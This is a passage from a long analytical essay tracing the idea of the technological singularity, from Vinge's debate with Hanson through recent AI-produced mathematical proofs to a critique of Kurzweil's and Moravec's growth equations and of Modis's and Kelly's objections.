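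He said that he enjoyed speculating about superhumans himself, and that in a slow transition such speculation would be "a matter of life and death", but he didn't rebuke his fans. He attached a 1996 essay as a sample, in which he imagined billions of connected minds that merge to work on a hard problem and then separate. They compete much as bacteria and corporations do, so that the losers' knowledge survives. He called this one "possible flavor of unknowability", and marked the phrase with a "sic" and a smile.

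Vinge also named signs to watch for beforehand. If engineers kept designing large systems by exact, deterministic methods, he would bet on software reaching a ceiling. If they turned to less predictable methods resembling biology, he thought the singularity was likely. Other signs would be lasting technological unemployment and research groups that made rapid progress without running short of scientists. In a message that Hanson forwarded on 16 September, Vinge ranked a very sudden takeoff, arising from networks of many small computing devices, as the most probable outcome, followed by no singularity at all. These predictions are consistent with the idea of a wall because they concern the approach to the singularity rather than what lies beyond it.

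Early in the discussion, Hanson was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", and he thought the central issue was now timing. Most thoughtful people would agree that humanity's descendants might be very hard to picture after another billion years of progress. Vinge suggested that this much change could happen within a few years, but Hanson could not find an analysis to support this.

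Vinge relied on his 1993 argument that faster minds would speed up progress, just as human imagination had outpaced natural selection. Hanson replied that progress had sped up enormously between a hundred thousand years ago and about a century ago, although human brains had not become faster. Computers had since become vastly faster, but the rate of progress had not increased much. Finney thought computers might still account for too little of the world's total thinking power to make a difference.

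The speed of the change affects what people could know. If it took a thousand generations, each generation might understand the next quite well, but if it took a few years, the first generation would have to make sense of the whole change at once.

On 16 September, Hanson gave up trying to get a specific concept from Vinge, with the words "O.K. Uncle". He had expected one he could criticise, but had concluded that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come when superhumans arrived.

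### Horizon or singularity

Alexander Chislenko, one of the 13 commentators, had proposed the term "Concept Horizon" instead of "singularity". In the early 1970s his father, a theoretical biologist, had drawn him a graph of evolution from the first galaxies to modern technology. The doubling times for complexity lay on a straight line that met the axis at 2030, which thrilled Chislenko as a boy. By 1998 he no longer believed in any such single point. He recalled that people had watched population growth with excitement until it slowed, and then energy use until that slowed too. They turned next to expansion into space, but moved on to computer memory and speed before it had time to slow. He preferred "horizon" because it implies an observer and "an ever-elusive position". He thought the singularity had already arrived for most people, because the future had become so confusing to them.

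Michael Lorrey developed a similar idea on the email list. "The singularity is ALWAYS in the future," he wrote. "It will NEVER be reached." He reasoned that if people become more intelligent as technology advances, they can also see further ahead, so the limit of their foresight moves further away as they approach it.

Replying to the case for "horizon" on 19 September, Vinge agreed that someone who became greater than human "would regard the singularity more properly as a horizon". He still preferred "singularity", partly because the change would be so large, very likely comparable to the difference between a chimpanzee or a goldfish and a human. "Horizon" reminded him of earlier technological changes, which people had been flexible enough to absorb. He acknowledged that people with enhanced minds "might take it in stride".

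He also objected that a horizon implies a traveller who remains the same person throughout the journey. If the change is large or fast enough, it may be unclear whether anyone has made the journey. One could call a child an enhanced version of the four-cell embryo it came from, but Vinge did not think "horizon" described such a change well. His other example was computer networks, where processes change and regroup easily. If each process had the power of a human mind, the idea of a lasting self might no longer apply, and he found it hard to see this as "us" moving on to better things. He did grant that "horizon" has the advantage of implying that the change is ongoing.

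The point about size assumes that superhuman minds would be to people as people are to goldfish, which Hanson had denied. The point about identity is more interesting, but it doesn't show that the future is unknowable. An embryo cannot foresee childhood because it has no mind, not because the change is so large. A five-year-old is a better comparison. She cannot understand a mortgage or most of her parents' marriage, but she will later understand both, and hardly anyone would say that she has become a different person.

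### If the limit moves

If the limit depends on the observer, the singularity can be dated only for a particular observer. Bostrom had drawn this conclusion a year before Hanson's discussion, in the message *Re: Black Goo* (Bostrom, 1997), where he called a singularity defined by the failure of prediction "observer-moment relative". It would not occur for him if he found a way to make some meaningful prediction, even if computing power was exploding around him. In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, More similarly said that a prediction horizon need not be a specific point in time. On this view, Vinge's window from 2005 to 2030 can date the arrival of superhuman intelligence, but people would lose their foresight at different times.

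Vinge's wall still differs from Hanson's fog. In the fog, a forecaster who can always see twenty years ahead could see as far as 2018 in 1998 and can see as far as 2046 in 2026. Vinge's wall stands at an event, so it gets nearer each year for anyone whose mind stays the same. If superhuman intelligence arrives in 2030, a forecaster had 32 intelligible years ahead in 1998 and has four in 2026. One could look for this by checking whether, say, ten-year forecasts have become less accurate. A decline would not prove that a wall is coming, because ordinary acceleration would also make forecasts worse, but a wall close ahead should make ten-year forecasts fail badly.

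People who improved their own minds as fast as technology improved would never meet the wall beyond which the future is unknowable. Like the heroine of Stiegler's story, they would understand their reasons for every step. Only people left behind would meet the wall, and whether that included most of humanity would depend on who could get the improvements and how quickly.

It also matters whether the observer is a person or a group. Damien Sullivan had heard that no single person could fully understand a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel, and argued that companies were already superhuman intelligences. He thought the singularity had already happened as far as superhuman accomplishments went. Vinge recalled that an audience member at his 1982 panel had placed the singularity centuries in the past. If the observer is an individual, people crossed the limit long ago and have managed quite well, since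 a passenger can know roughly what a 747 will do without understanding it. The limit may still lie ahead for humanity as a whole, but anyone arguing for this has to show that what one person cannot understand would also be beyond millions of people working together with computers.

### Whether mathematicians can follow AI

Mathematicians now face a small version of this problem. AI systems have solved many problems that had defeated people for decades, and a program called Lean can check the solutions by testing each step of a formal proof. A mathematician can therefore know that a theorem is true without knowing why. People still have to check that the formal statement means what it should, as Zvi Mowshowitz cautioned in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (2026).

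Mathematicians have understood at least some of these proofs. In 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* called the insight elegant, although people had to rewrite the proof to make it clear. In August OpenAI announced solutions to ten more open problems. People had prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the company released the model's account of its thinking.

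In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best solution to certain hard problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that month in *The Mathocalypse*. She must have understood a good part of the proof to recognise that.

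The same release also shows that predicting a result is different from understanding it. It included a faster method of multiplying whole numbers. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes an assessment that very few people would have predicted this method. Mathematicians who had not foreseen it could still see at once what it meant.

Other proofs are much harder to understand. In *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), Peter Woit, who writes about mathematics and physics, discussed two researchers' work on the equations of the strong nuclear force. They had an AI-assisted proof that a theory of this kind exists in four dimensions, but it ran to tens of thousands of unchecked pages, and Woit called it useless in that form. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, produced with Anthropic's Claude. According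 to the Romanian report *Un matematician celebru este uluit de descoperirile recente făcute cu AI* (2026), the proof's Lean code has about 17.4 million lines, and fully understanding the recent proofs could take years. Just reading the code at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about 600 days.

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, had already warned about this in September. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026), they wrote that solving problems is only a proxy for "conceptual understanding and insight". New ideas become part of mathematics through years of talks, discussion and simplification, until a student can learn them from a textbook. The medallists feared that AI companies were announcing results too quickly for this process, and that unless mathematicians were willing to do this work, ideas conceived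 by AI "would never become fully alive". The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026) noted that their letter came three days after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, produced by thousands of AI agents in 88 hours.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, thought the difficulty was not so new. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he pointed to the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof that runs to thousands of pages and that no individual can fully absorb. He thought it might likewise take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI system produces. This repeats Hanson's point about groups of people, and it is a good point as long as the mathematicians can keep up with the system.

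In a November post quoted by Freedom Bunker (2026), Aaronson wrote that old questions were now getting "straight-up answered" instead of being resolved slowly through a "drip-drip-drip of clues". He added that the past week felt much as he had always imagined the beginning of an AI singularity.

If so, it resembles von Neumann's singularity more than Vinge's. The medallists complain that results arrive too fast and with too little explanation, not that the ideas are beyond human minds. Like Mark Twain in Vinge's example, mathematicians might catch up if progress paused. The evidence does support Vinge's milder claim, at least in mathematics, because people understand some important new advances less well than they understood earlier ones when those arrived.

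It is weak evidence against his stronger claim. People chose most of the problems, the models learned from human mathematics, and the companies wanted mathematicians to be able to read the answers. Proofs are also unusually easy to study, since the goal is clear and a computer can confirm each step. A society run by superhuman minds might have goals that nobody had stated in advance, and no equivalent of Lean to check an explanation of them. Today's systems also fall short of the all-round superiority Vinge had in mind. To put mathematicians in the goldfish's position, a machine would have to produce a proof that the best of them could not understand even after years of study and explanation. The hardest proofs are only a few months old, so nobody has had time to find out whether any of them is that hard to understand.

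## Kurzweil's singularity without an infinity, 1999 to 2005

Vinge drew no curve for his singularity, but the inventor Ray Kurzweil drew dozens for his own, none of which reaches infinity. Kurzweil had built machines that read print and recognise speech. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he recalled that he started studying trends in technology because an invention has to suit the world that exists when it is finished, and he thought that most inventions fail because the timing is wrong. His study led him to what he called the law of accelerating returns, which he presented in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and developed in a long essay two years later.

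### The law of accelerating returns

The law is the claim that evolutionary processes, including technology, speed up exponentially. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, explained this by positive feedback, in which the products of one stage become the tools of the next. For example, engineers use existing computers to design new ones. He pointed to the shrinking gaps between milestones. The first steps in the history of life took billions of years, the big changes of the Cambrian explosion took tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* emerged in hundreds of thousands. By AD 1000 a major change in technology took a century or two, and by 2001 it took a few years. He estimated that the pace of change was doubling every decade.

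In the 2005 book he turned this into a series of intervals. At the pace of the year 2000, the progress of the whole twentieth century would have taken about twenty years. People would make that much progress again by 2014, and again in only seven more years. If the pace doubles every decade, each interval is more than half as long as the one before. The first four are about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and the sum of all the intervals is infinite. If the intervals instead kept halving, infinite progress would fit in before 2028.

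Kurzweil thought that no single technology could grow exponentially forever. He argued that each method, or "paradigm", follows an S-curve, and that when it nears its limit, engineers switch to another method with a higher limit. He counted Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as the fifth paradigm of computing. The first four were electromechanical calculators, then machines built from relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

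A chain of S-curves adds up to an exponential if each method has a limit a thousand times higher than the last and the methods arrive at equal intervals. If the intervals lengthen, or the limits rise by shrinking factors, growth slows. Kurzweil expected new methods to keep coming because, he argued, technology draws on its own accumulated knowledge, which doesn't run out the way food and space do for rabbits in a new country. In a contribution to Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he added that an evolutionary process also draws its options from the "chaos" of the larger system around it. These are reasons to expect more inventions, but not to expect them at any particular rate.

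Kurzweil based the rate on data, especially a plot of 49 calculating machines from across the twentieth century, which he also described in Scientific American's *merging of mind and machine*. The plot shows how much computing speed $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but the line through his machines curved upwards. He estimated that speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the end of the century. He concluded that the growth was double exponential.

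### Where the second exponential comes from

Kurzweil derived this curve from three quantities: V, the computing power that a fixed sum will buy; W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers; and N, the total amount spent on computing. Better knowledge makes better computers, so he took V to be proportional to W. Better computers help people learn faster, so he took dW/dt to be proportional to V. Together these give

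dW/dt = aW,

where a is a constant, and this is ordinary exponential growth. He then added spending. If spending also grows exponentially, the world has more computers at work as well as better ones, and the rule becomes

dW/dt = ae^(ct)W,

where c is the growth rate of spending. Suppose that knowledge is growing by 20% a year at the start and that spending doubles every 14 years. The growth rate of knowledge is then 40% after 14 years and 80% after 28. The solution is double exponential, and W is finite at every date.

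The solution printed in Kurzweil's 2001 essay mistakenly has t² in the exponent, which makes the growth rate rise by the same amount every year instead of exponentially. He corrected it in "The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited," the appendix to his 2005 book.

His equations also give slower growth than his explanation of them implies. He wrote that people spend more on a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. In the equation, however, spending depends only on time, so it would grow just as fast if computers stopped improving. If spending instead rose in proportion to V, as his explanation suggests, dW/dt would be proportional to W², and knowledge would reach infinity at a definite date. The same would happen if spending rose in proportion to any other positive power of V, such as its square root.

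A thought experiment in both the essay and the book also points towards a blow-up. Kurzweil imagined a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent and a thousand times faster than scientists today. A year would be like a millennium for them, and they would use it to make themselves more intelligent and faster still. Once they were a million times faster, they would make a century of progress in an hour. If each thousandfold gain in speed takes the same thousand years of thought, the first gain takes a year, the second about nine hours and the third about half a minute. Infinitely many gains then fit into little more than a year. This would be an extreme version of Good's intelligence explosion, but Kurzweil's equations contain nothing like it.

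### Moravec's infinity

Hans Moravec, the roboticist whose hardware trends Vinge had used in 1993, was willing to accept an infinity. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) began by assuming that each new piece of knowledge (W) multiplies computing power (V), so that V = e^W. If one discovery halved the calculation a problem needs and another doubled a chip's speed, someone with both could solve the problem four times as fast.

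When people do all the inventing at a steady pace, W rises in a straight line and V grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. When computers do all of it, at a rate proportional to their speed, the result is the hyperbola V = −1/t, where t is negative before the singularity and zero when it arrives. Moravec thought it most realistic that people would keep working steadily while computers gradually overtook them. This gives

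V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1),

which is almost exactly exponential at first and almost exactly hyperbolic at the end. If computing power doubles every two years in the early stage, the curve is still within 1% of a plain exponential fourteen years before it reaches infinity.

Moravec decided that V = e^W was too optimistic. New knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect, and searching a growing store of knowledge may take more and more computing. He weakened the assumption in steps, but his equations still produced an infinity until he made V simply proportional to W, as Kurzweil had assumed. The infinity returned if the number of computers also rose in proportion to W, so that their total power rose as W².

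In an exchange with Kurzweil and Vinge, Moravec covered the cases between W and W² with a single equation:

dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n).

If x starts at 1, the solution is x = (n/(n − t))^n, which reaches infinity at t = n. A larger n therefore postpones the infinity without removing it. When n is 1, this is the ordinary hyperbolic rule. When n is 100, the exponent in the growth equation is only 1.01, but x still reaches infinity at t = 100.

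Kurzweil preferred

dx/dt = x(1 + log x),

where the logarithm is the natural one. This is the double exponential rule, which never reaches infinity. He based the logarithm on the value of networks. Robert Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, had proposed that the value of a network rises with the square of the number of its users. Kurzweil thought this overstated, because when the Internet doubles in size, its value to any one user rises but doesn't double. He took the value to each user to be proportional to log n, where n is now the number of users, and the value of the whole network to be proportional to n log n. With Metcalfe's square in its place, his own equation would have blown up.

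In the appendix, Kurzweil gave two more reasons for rejecting Moravec's kind of curve. He found it hard to imagine infinite knowledge when matter and energy are apparently finite, and he thought the trends to date matched a double exponential.

Finite resources count against his own curve too, only later. He summarised the data for the twentieth century with the formula

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^T − 11),

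where S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys and T is the number of centuries since 1900. By about 2131, the formula gives 10⁹⁰, which is Kurzweil's estimate of the capacity of the entire universe. He accepted that physical limits would become an issue within a couple of centuries. They rule out both curves in the end, and give no reason to prefer either one for the decades before.

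The match with past trends is no better a reason, and Kurzweil and Moravec agreed that no one could choose between their equations using past data. A curve of Moravec's type, with n at about 26, agrees with Kurzweil's formula in 1900, 1950 and 2000. Between those dates the two curves stay within a factor of two of each other, while computing per dollar rises about 250 trillion times. The Moravec-type curve then reaches infinity in 2039, when Kurzweil's formula gives about 10²².

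Kurzweil could keep the word "singularity" without the infinity because he was using it as a metaphor for an event horizon. In the *Singularity Chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil* (2002), he said that "what appears to be an event horizon" from outside a black hole looks different from inside, and that anyone who merged with the technology could keep up and would see no break. Vinge recalled that Moravec had once made much the same point, that someone "riding the curve of intellect improvement" would see no singularity.

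### How Kurzweil arrived at 2045

Kurzweil's 2005 book defines the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it permanently transforms human life. The definition doesn't require anything to become infinite or unforeseeable. Kurzweil traced the idea to a remark by von Neumann, reported by Ulam. He took the remark to mean that progress is exponential, although Ulam wrote only that progress was "ever accelerating".

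Kurzweil also described the singularity as the nearly vertical phase of exponential growth. An exponential curve has no such phase, because how steep it looks depends on the scale of the graph. By his formula, the annual growth rate of computing per dollar would rise from about 84% in 2005 to about 171% in 2045.

One of Kurzweil's parables suggests a better way to date the singularity. Lily pads on a lake double in number every few days. The owner sees that they cover less than 1% of the water and goes on holiday. A few weeks later, after seven doublings, they cover the whole lake. The pads reach a turning point only because the lake has a fixed size. Kurzweil likewise needed something of fixed size to compare computers with, and he chose the combined power of all human brains.

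AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the argument. Its main steps are these:

1. A human brain performs the equivalent of about 10¹⁶ calculations per second.
2. Ten billion brains, a round figure for humanity, therefore perform about 10²⁶.
3. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second.
4. The world will spend about $1 trillion a year on computing, which is a billion times $1,000. Each year's new machines will therefore have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

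On this basis, Kurzweil (2005), in *So what is the singularity?*, set the date at 2045.

He expected one year's new machines to match all human brains much earlier, in the early 2030s, but he did not think that this would expand intelligence enough to count as a singularity. AI Impacts could not see why the disruption should wait until the machines were a billion times more powerful. With spending of $1 trillion a year, the formula in his appendix gives these dates for different thresholds:

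| One year's new machines, compared with all human brains | Year |
|---|---|
| equal | 2026 |
| 1,000 times | 2034 |
| 1 million times | 2042 |
| 1 billion times | 2049 |
| 1 trillion times | 2055 |

Nothing special happens to the curve in any of these years. Someone who considered a thousandfold advantage profound enough could use the same curve to date the singularity to 2034.

The table also has 2049 where the book has 2045. Kurzweil himself gave 2049 in the appendix as the year when $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second. For 2045, the formula gives about one-fortieth of that.

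The figures within his argument are less consistent with each other. He expected $1,000 to buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s and 10²⁶ in the mid-2040s. That requires thirty doublings in about thirteen years, or one every five months. But in the same year he wrote that information technology was doubling in power about every year, or a billionfold in thirty years. He thought specialised chips and idle computers on the Internet might make the early-2030s figure a thousand times higher. In that case a doubling every eight months would be enough, which is close to what the formula gives for the 2040s.

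The estimate of the brain's computing capacity affects the date much less. Kurzweil thought that simulating every detail of every neuron might take 10¹⁹ calculations per second instead of 10¹⁶. Under the formula, this thousandfold increase would delay the billionfold threshold by only about six years.

Kurzweil acknowledged that fast enough hardware would not make machines intelligent without the right software. He expected scientists to learn how the brain works by scanning it in ever finer detail, and to have effective models of all its regions by the mid-2020s. He predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which judges converse by text and try to tell the computer from a person.

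In the 2002 chat, Yudkowsky asked how superintelligent AI could arrive in 2029 but the singularity not until the 2040s. Kurzweil answered that one human-level machine would not immediately cause the singularity, because people would need more time to build many such machines, improve them and combine them with nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules). The sixteen years he put between human-level machines and the singularity would be a soft takeoff in Vinge's terms.

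### The black hole in the Epilogue

Kurzweil defended his use of the word "singularity" in the book's epilogue. He accepted that computation, memory and intelligence would stay finite but thought they would reach levels that seem infinite to people today. His limit of 10⁹⁰ calculations per second for the universe is 10⁶⁴ times his figure for all human brains.

He then speculated that a future civilisation might spread into other universes and that its intelligence could then exceed any finite level. He wrote that this is "exactly what we can say for singularities in mathematical functions", but this is incorrect because at a mathematical singularity of this kind, the quantity passes every finite level before a definite date. Exponential growth, and even linear growth, can also exceed any finite level, but would need unlimited time to pass them all.

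Kurzweil held that physics has no real infinities either. In theory, he wrote, a singularity is a point of infinite density, but quantum uncertainty prevents such a point from existing, so in physics too the word refers to unimaginably large values. Most physicists expect general relativity to fail before curvature becomes infinite, but they have no tested quantum theory of gravity to replace it, and the uncertainty principle alone doesn't settle the question. Quantum mechanics doesn't forbid infinite values in general, since the position of a particle with an exactly defined momentum would be infinitely uncertain. The theoretical singularity also isn't simply a point of great density, since Schwarzschild's solution contains a singularity but no matter.

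Kurzweil made another mistake in the first chapter, where he wrote that black holes got their name because light could not escape a star once it had reached infinite density. Light is trapped as soon as the star lies within its Schwarzschild radius, when its density can still be quite low. For a billion solar masses, the average density is then about 18 kilograms per cubic metre, less than a fiftieth that of water.

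Kurzweil's comparison with the event horizon works better, since a horizon does hide what lies behind it, but he confused the horizon with the singularity. The unimaginably large values occur near the singularity, whereas a traveller can cross the horizon of a big enough black hole without noticing. His remark in the 2002 chat that the horizon looks different from inside is therefore physically correct. He added that people could avoid being crushed by merging with the technology, but the comparison fails there because nobody who has crossed the horizon of a non-rotating black hole can avoid the singularity.

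Kurzweil's physics is weakest where he claims that people can see inside a black hole. He wrote that pairs of particles appear near the horizon, and that sometimes one falls in while the other escapes. The escaping particles make up Hawking radiation, the heat that Hawking calculated black holes give off. They are entangled with the particles inside, so measurements on the two are correlated in a way that only quantum mechanics allows. Kurzweil concluded that the radiation reflects, in coded form, "what is happening inside the black hole".

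Hawking used the picture of particle pairs himself, but only as an aid to the imagination. His calculation follows quantum fields through the collapse of a star and doesn't depend on pairs separating at the horizon. Kurzweil's "shower of particles" is also an exaggeration. A black hole of one solar mass would have a temperature of about 60 billionths of a degree above absolute zero. The faint radiation that fills space is at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, so the black hole would absorb far more than it gave off. Astronomers have never detected Hawking radiation from a black hole.

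Entanglement also cannot carry messages, because measurements on the particle outside give the same spread of results whatever happens to its partner inside. In Hawking's original argument, the radiation looks random because it is entangled with the interior, and an observer outside has only half of each pair.

Kurzweil was right that Hawking had changed his mind by 2005, but Hawking had accepted only that information survives when a black hole disappears. If it does, the radiation emitted late must be correlated with the radiation emitted early. An observer would have to collect a large share of the radiation before she could read any of the information, and a black hole of one solar mass would take about 10⁶⁷ years to evaporate. She would then learn what had fallen in, but she still couldn't watch events inside.

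Kurzweil had a better argument that does not depend on the radiation. People have worked out a good deal about black holes without entering one, and he believed they could gain "meaningful insights" into life after the singularity in the same way. Physicists can do this because their equations hold outside the horizon and continue smoothly across it. Kurzweil's equations also continue smoothly past 2045, but they describe computing power and knowledge of how to build computers, so nobody could use them to work out how people will live or what they will want.

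Kurzweil asked how people could imagine what a civilisation capable of 10⁶⁰ calculations per second would think and do in 2099, and he admitted that he had found it "difficult, although not impossible" to look beyond the horizon. This is close to the milder claim Vinge had accepted in 1998, that the future will be harder to understand than past advances were.

### What the 2024 sequel changed

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept both of his dates, 2029 for the Turing test and 2045 for the singularity. He was also more explicit about what the word meant, writing that "I use the term as a metaphor" and that exponential growth does not imply infinity. The metaphor stands for people's inability to comprehend such a radical change with their present intelligence, though he expected them to enhance their minds quickly enough to adapt as it happened.

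His physics had not improved much. To show that a physical singularity is not infinite either, he wrote that quantum mechanics cannot account for "a truly infinite amount of mass". But in general relativity the curvature, or the density of the collapsing matter, grows without limit, while the mass stays finite. A black hole formed from ten solar masses of matter has a mass of at most ten Suns.

Kurzweil now expects a smaller change than he once did. Galeon and Reedy reported in *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045* (2017) that he was still saying people would multiply their effective intelligence "a billion fold" by 2045. In the sequel, people connect their brains to simulated neurons in the cloud and extend their minds "many millions-fold" by that year. Neither figure is directly comparable with his 2005 figure of a billion, which referred to all the machines built in one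 year.

Kurzweil also revised the curve. He now described the growth of computing per dollar as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means an ordinary exponential, with a doubling time of about sixteen months. In 2005 he had put the doubling time at about a year, and his double exponential formula would have shortened it to about eleven months by 2023.

In his 2005 book, Kurzweil wrote that technology was beginning to reach the "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable. In the sequel, he wrote that the sharply steepening part of the curve had begun in the early 2020s. An exponential plotted up to the present on an ordinary scale always appears to have a recent bend.

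## Whether Kurzweil's curves support the forecast, from 2005

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* magazine, argued that because this bend moves, Kurzweil could not use it to date the singularity. In his 2006 essay *The Singularity Is Always Near*, he wrote that an observer at any point on the curve would think the singularity was about to happen. The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis made the same objection to Kurzweil's "knee" in *The Singularity Myth* (2006).

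Kurzweil largely agreed in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), writing that an exponential looks the same everywhere and that the singularity is not a discrete event. He argued that what matters is the level the curve has reached. Only a few thousand scientists cared when the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet, doubled from 10,000 nodes to 20,000. About ten years later the network doubled from 10 million to 20 million, and the consequences were much greater even though the curve had the same shape.

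This is a good answer, but it makes the date depend on a chosen level of computing power, such as the billion times that of all human brains that Kurzweil used for 2045. Kelly's objection therefore defeats any forecast that relies on how the graph looks, but it doesn't settle whether computing will reach a given level on time.

### The milestone chart

Kelly also attacked "Countdown to Singularity", a chart near the start of Kurzweil's book. Each dot is a major event in the history of life or technology. Its horizontal position shows how many years ago the event happened, and its height shows the time until the next event. Both scales are logarithmic, and the dots fall close to a straight line running down towards the present.

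A list of events can produce such a line without any acceleration in history. Suppose a historian picks three events from every tenfold span of time, at 1,000, 464, 215 and 100 years ago and so on. The waits are 536, 249 and 115 years, so each wait is about 54% of the time left until the present. On a log-log chart, these points lie on a straight line. The wait shrinks to nothing at the present, whenever the historian happens to live. As Kelly put it, Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and found the singularity happening then. (Franklin had died in 1790, but the point stands.)

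The straight line on Kurzweil's chart represents hyperbolic growth, not exponential growth. If the wait between events is a fixed fraction of the time left, the rate of new events is proportional to one divided by the time left. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* accordingly describes these milestones with an equation that has a mathematical singularity. Kurzweil said that nothing would become infinite, but his chart, taken literally, implies an infinite rate of change when the time left reaches zero.

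The data came from Modis, who had warned about their quality. He had collected fourteen lists of milestones. One was his own guesswork, and another, from the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer, came without dates, so Modis added them. A third came from an assignment a biology professor had posted for a class. Only the astronomer Carl Sagan's list covered the whole period with its own dates. According to Modis, Kurzweil then added an average of thirteen of the lists as if it were one more list, and claimed fifteen independent sources.

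In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), Modis printed the 28 dates he had distilled from 302 milestones. They are spaced much like the historian's dates in the example, with two to four in every tenfold span from ten billion years ago to ten years ago. Modis had found them by sorting the milestones into logarithmic "buckets", which get wider further back in time. This method makes even spacing on a logarithmic scale more likely.

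He also suggested that memory might explain the whole pattern. Someone had told him that Facebook was as important as the Internet and belonged on the list. He doubted that Thomas Edison would have agreed, or that anyone would remember Facebook in a thousand years. If the chance of remembering an event is inversely proportional to its age, events that occur at a steady rate will produce the line on Kurzweil's chart.

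A list of memorable events can't show whether change has really accelerated or older events have just been forgotten. That doesn't mean the pace of change has been steady. Figures for population and economic output are much better evidence that change has been faster since 1800 than in the Middle Ages.

Kurzweil answered only part of this. The blogger Kevin Drum had extended the chart's line to the present, where the waits between events vanish, and Kurzweil called the extension "utterly invalid". He said that a straight line can be extended only on an ordinary time axis and that the chart was meant only to show acceleration, so by his own account it supports no forecast.

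Modis extended the pattern with a growth curve in which each milestone brings about 2.1 times as much change as the one before. The curve put the next milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. By 2022 they would be six days apart, and within another year the amount of change would be infinite. An S-curve fitted the same data slightly better and put the next two milestones in 2033 and 2078. In a later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis reported that the milestones predicted for 2009, 2015 and 2018 had not appeared. He was assessing his own predictions, and someone else might count the advances in AI since 2012 as a milestone, but nobody could identify one for every six days of 2022.

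### An S-curve with an unknown ceiling

Modis's main objection was that natural growth never stays exponential but follows the logistic function, the simplest S-curve. When growth has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, the exponential that matches its early stage is higher than the logistic curve by a fraction p/(1 − p). The difference is about 1% at 1% of the ceiling, 11% at 10%, and 100% at 50%. Someone with noisy data may therefore not notice the ceiling until growth is a good part of the way there.

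Modis tried to estimate the upper limit of computing growth from the curve's "knee", the point where growth begins to look explosive. In cases such as American oil production and world population, he judged that the knee came at between 3% and 28% of the final level. He argued that if computing reaches its knee in 2045, it would grow less than a hundredfold after that. The most powerful computers would then stay below 10²⁵ operations per second, compared with Kurzweil's forecast of 10⁵⁰ and beyond.

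This argument is weak because Modis had just shown that an exponential has no knee. He placed the knee in the historical cases by judgement, knowing roughly where the ceiling was.

S-curves have produced some accurate forecasts. Modis fitted one to US AIDS deaths up to 1988, when many people expected the exponential rise to continue. The curve levelled off at 2.3% of all deaths, and figures for the following years stayed close to it.

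But the ceiling depends heavily on the data a forecaster chooses. Modis's fit to twentieth-century world population gave a ceiling of 9 billion. When he fitted the same kind of curve to population since the time of Christ, the ceiling was 1.75 trillion, reached in about 2700. He gave the second figure an uncertainty of up to 75%, which is far too small to explain a difference of almost two hundred times.

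His forecasts for information technology were too low. He expected Internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off for a time at 33% of the population, but by 2024 about two-thirds of the world's people were online. In 2012 he allowed for less than an eightfold further increase in transistors per chip, but Nvidia's largest graphics processors went from about 7 billion transistors that year to 80 billion in 2022.

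Kurzweil relied on his chain of S-curves, in which new technologies keep replacing those that near their limits. Modis answered that the chain as a whole also follows an S-curve. This may well be true, but we still wouldn't know how high the overall curve rises before it levels off.

Research on how technologies improve favours Kurzweil here. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) reviews a large body of evidence that performance improves exponentially over the long term. Short stretches of the record can look like S-curves, but the flattening often doesn't last. For example, engineers thought that the optical equipment used to print chips was reaching its limit, but it kept improving. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) found that S-curves were the growth curves forecasters used most. The two findings need not conflict, because many forecasters study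 how far a product has spread, and a market share cannot exceed 100%, while speed per dollar has no such obvious ceiling.

### The complexity brake

Kurzweil's forecast needed software as well as hardware. In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who had also founded a brain research institute, and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *The Singularity Isn't Near* that software would take much longer. According to AI Impacts, they considered three routes: understanding the brain scientifically, copying it, or building something equivalent from scratch. They wrote that research into "every facet of the human brain" would have to speed up massively to meet Kurzweil's dates.

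They expected the opposite. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that understanding the brain was "getting harder as we learn more" because each closer look revealed more variation. They called this the "complexity brake".

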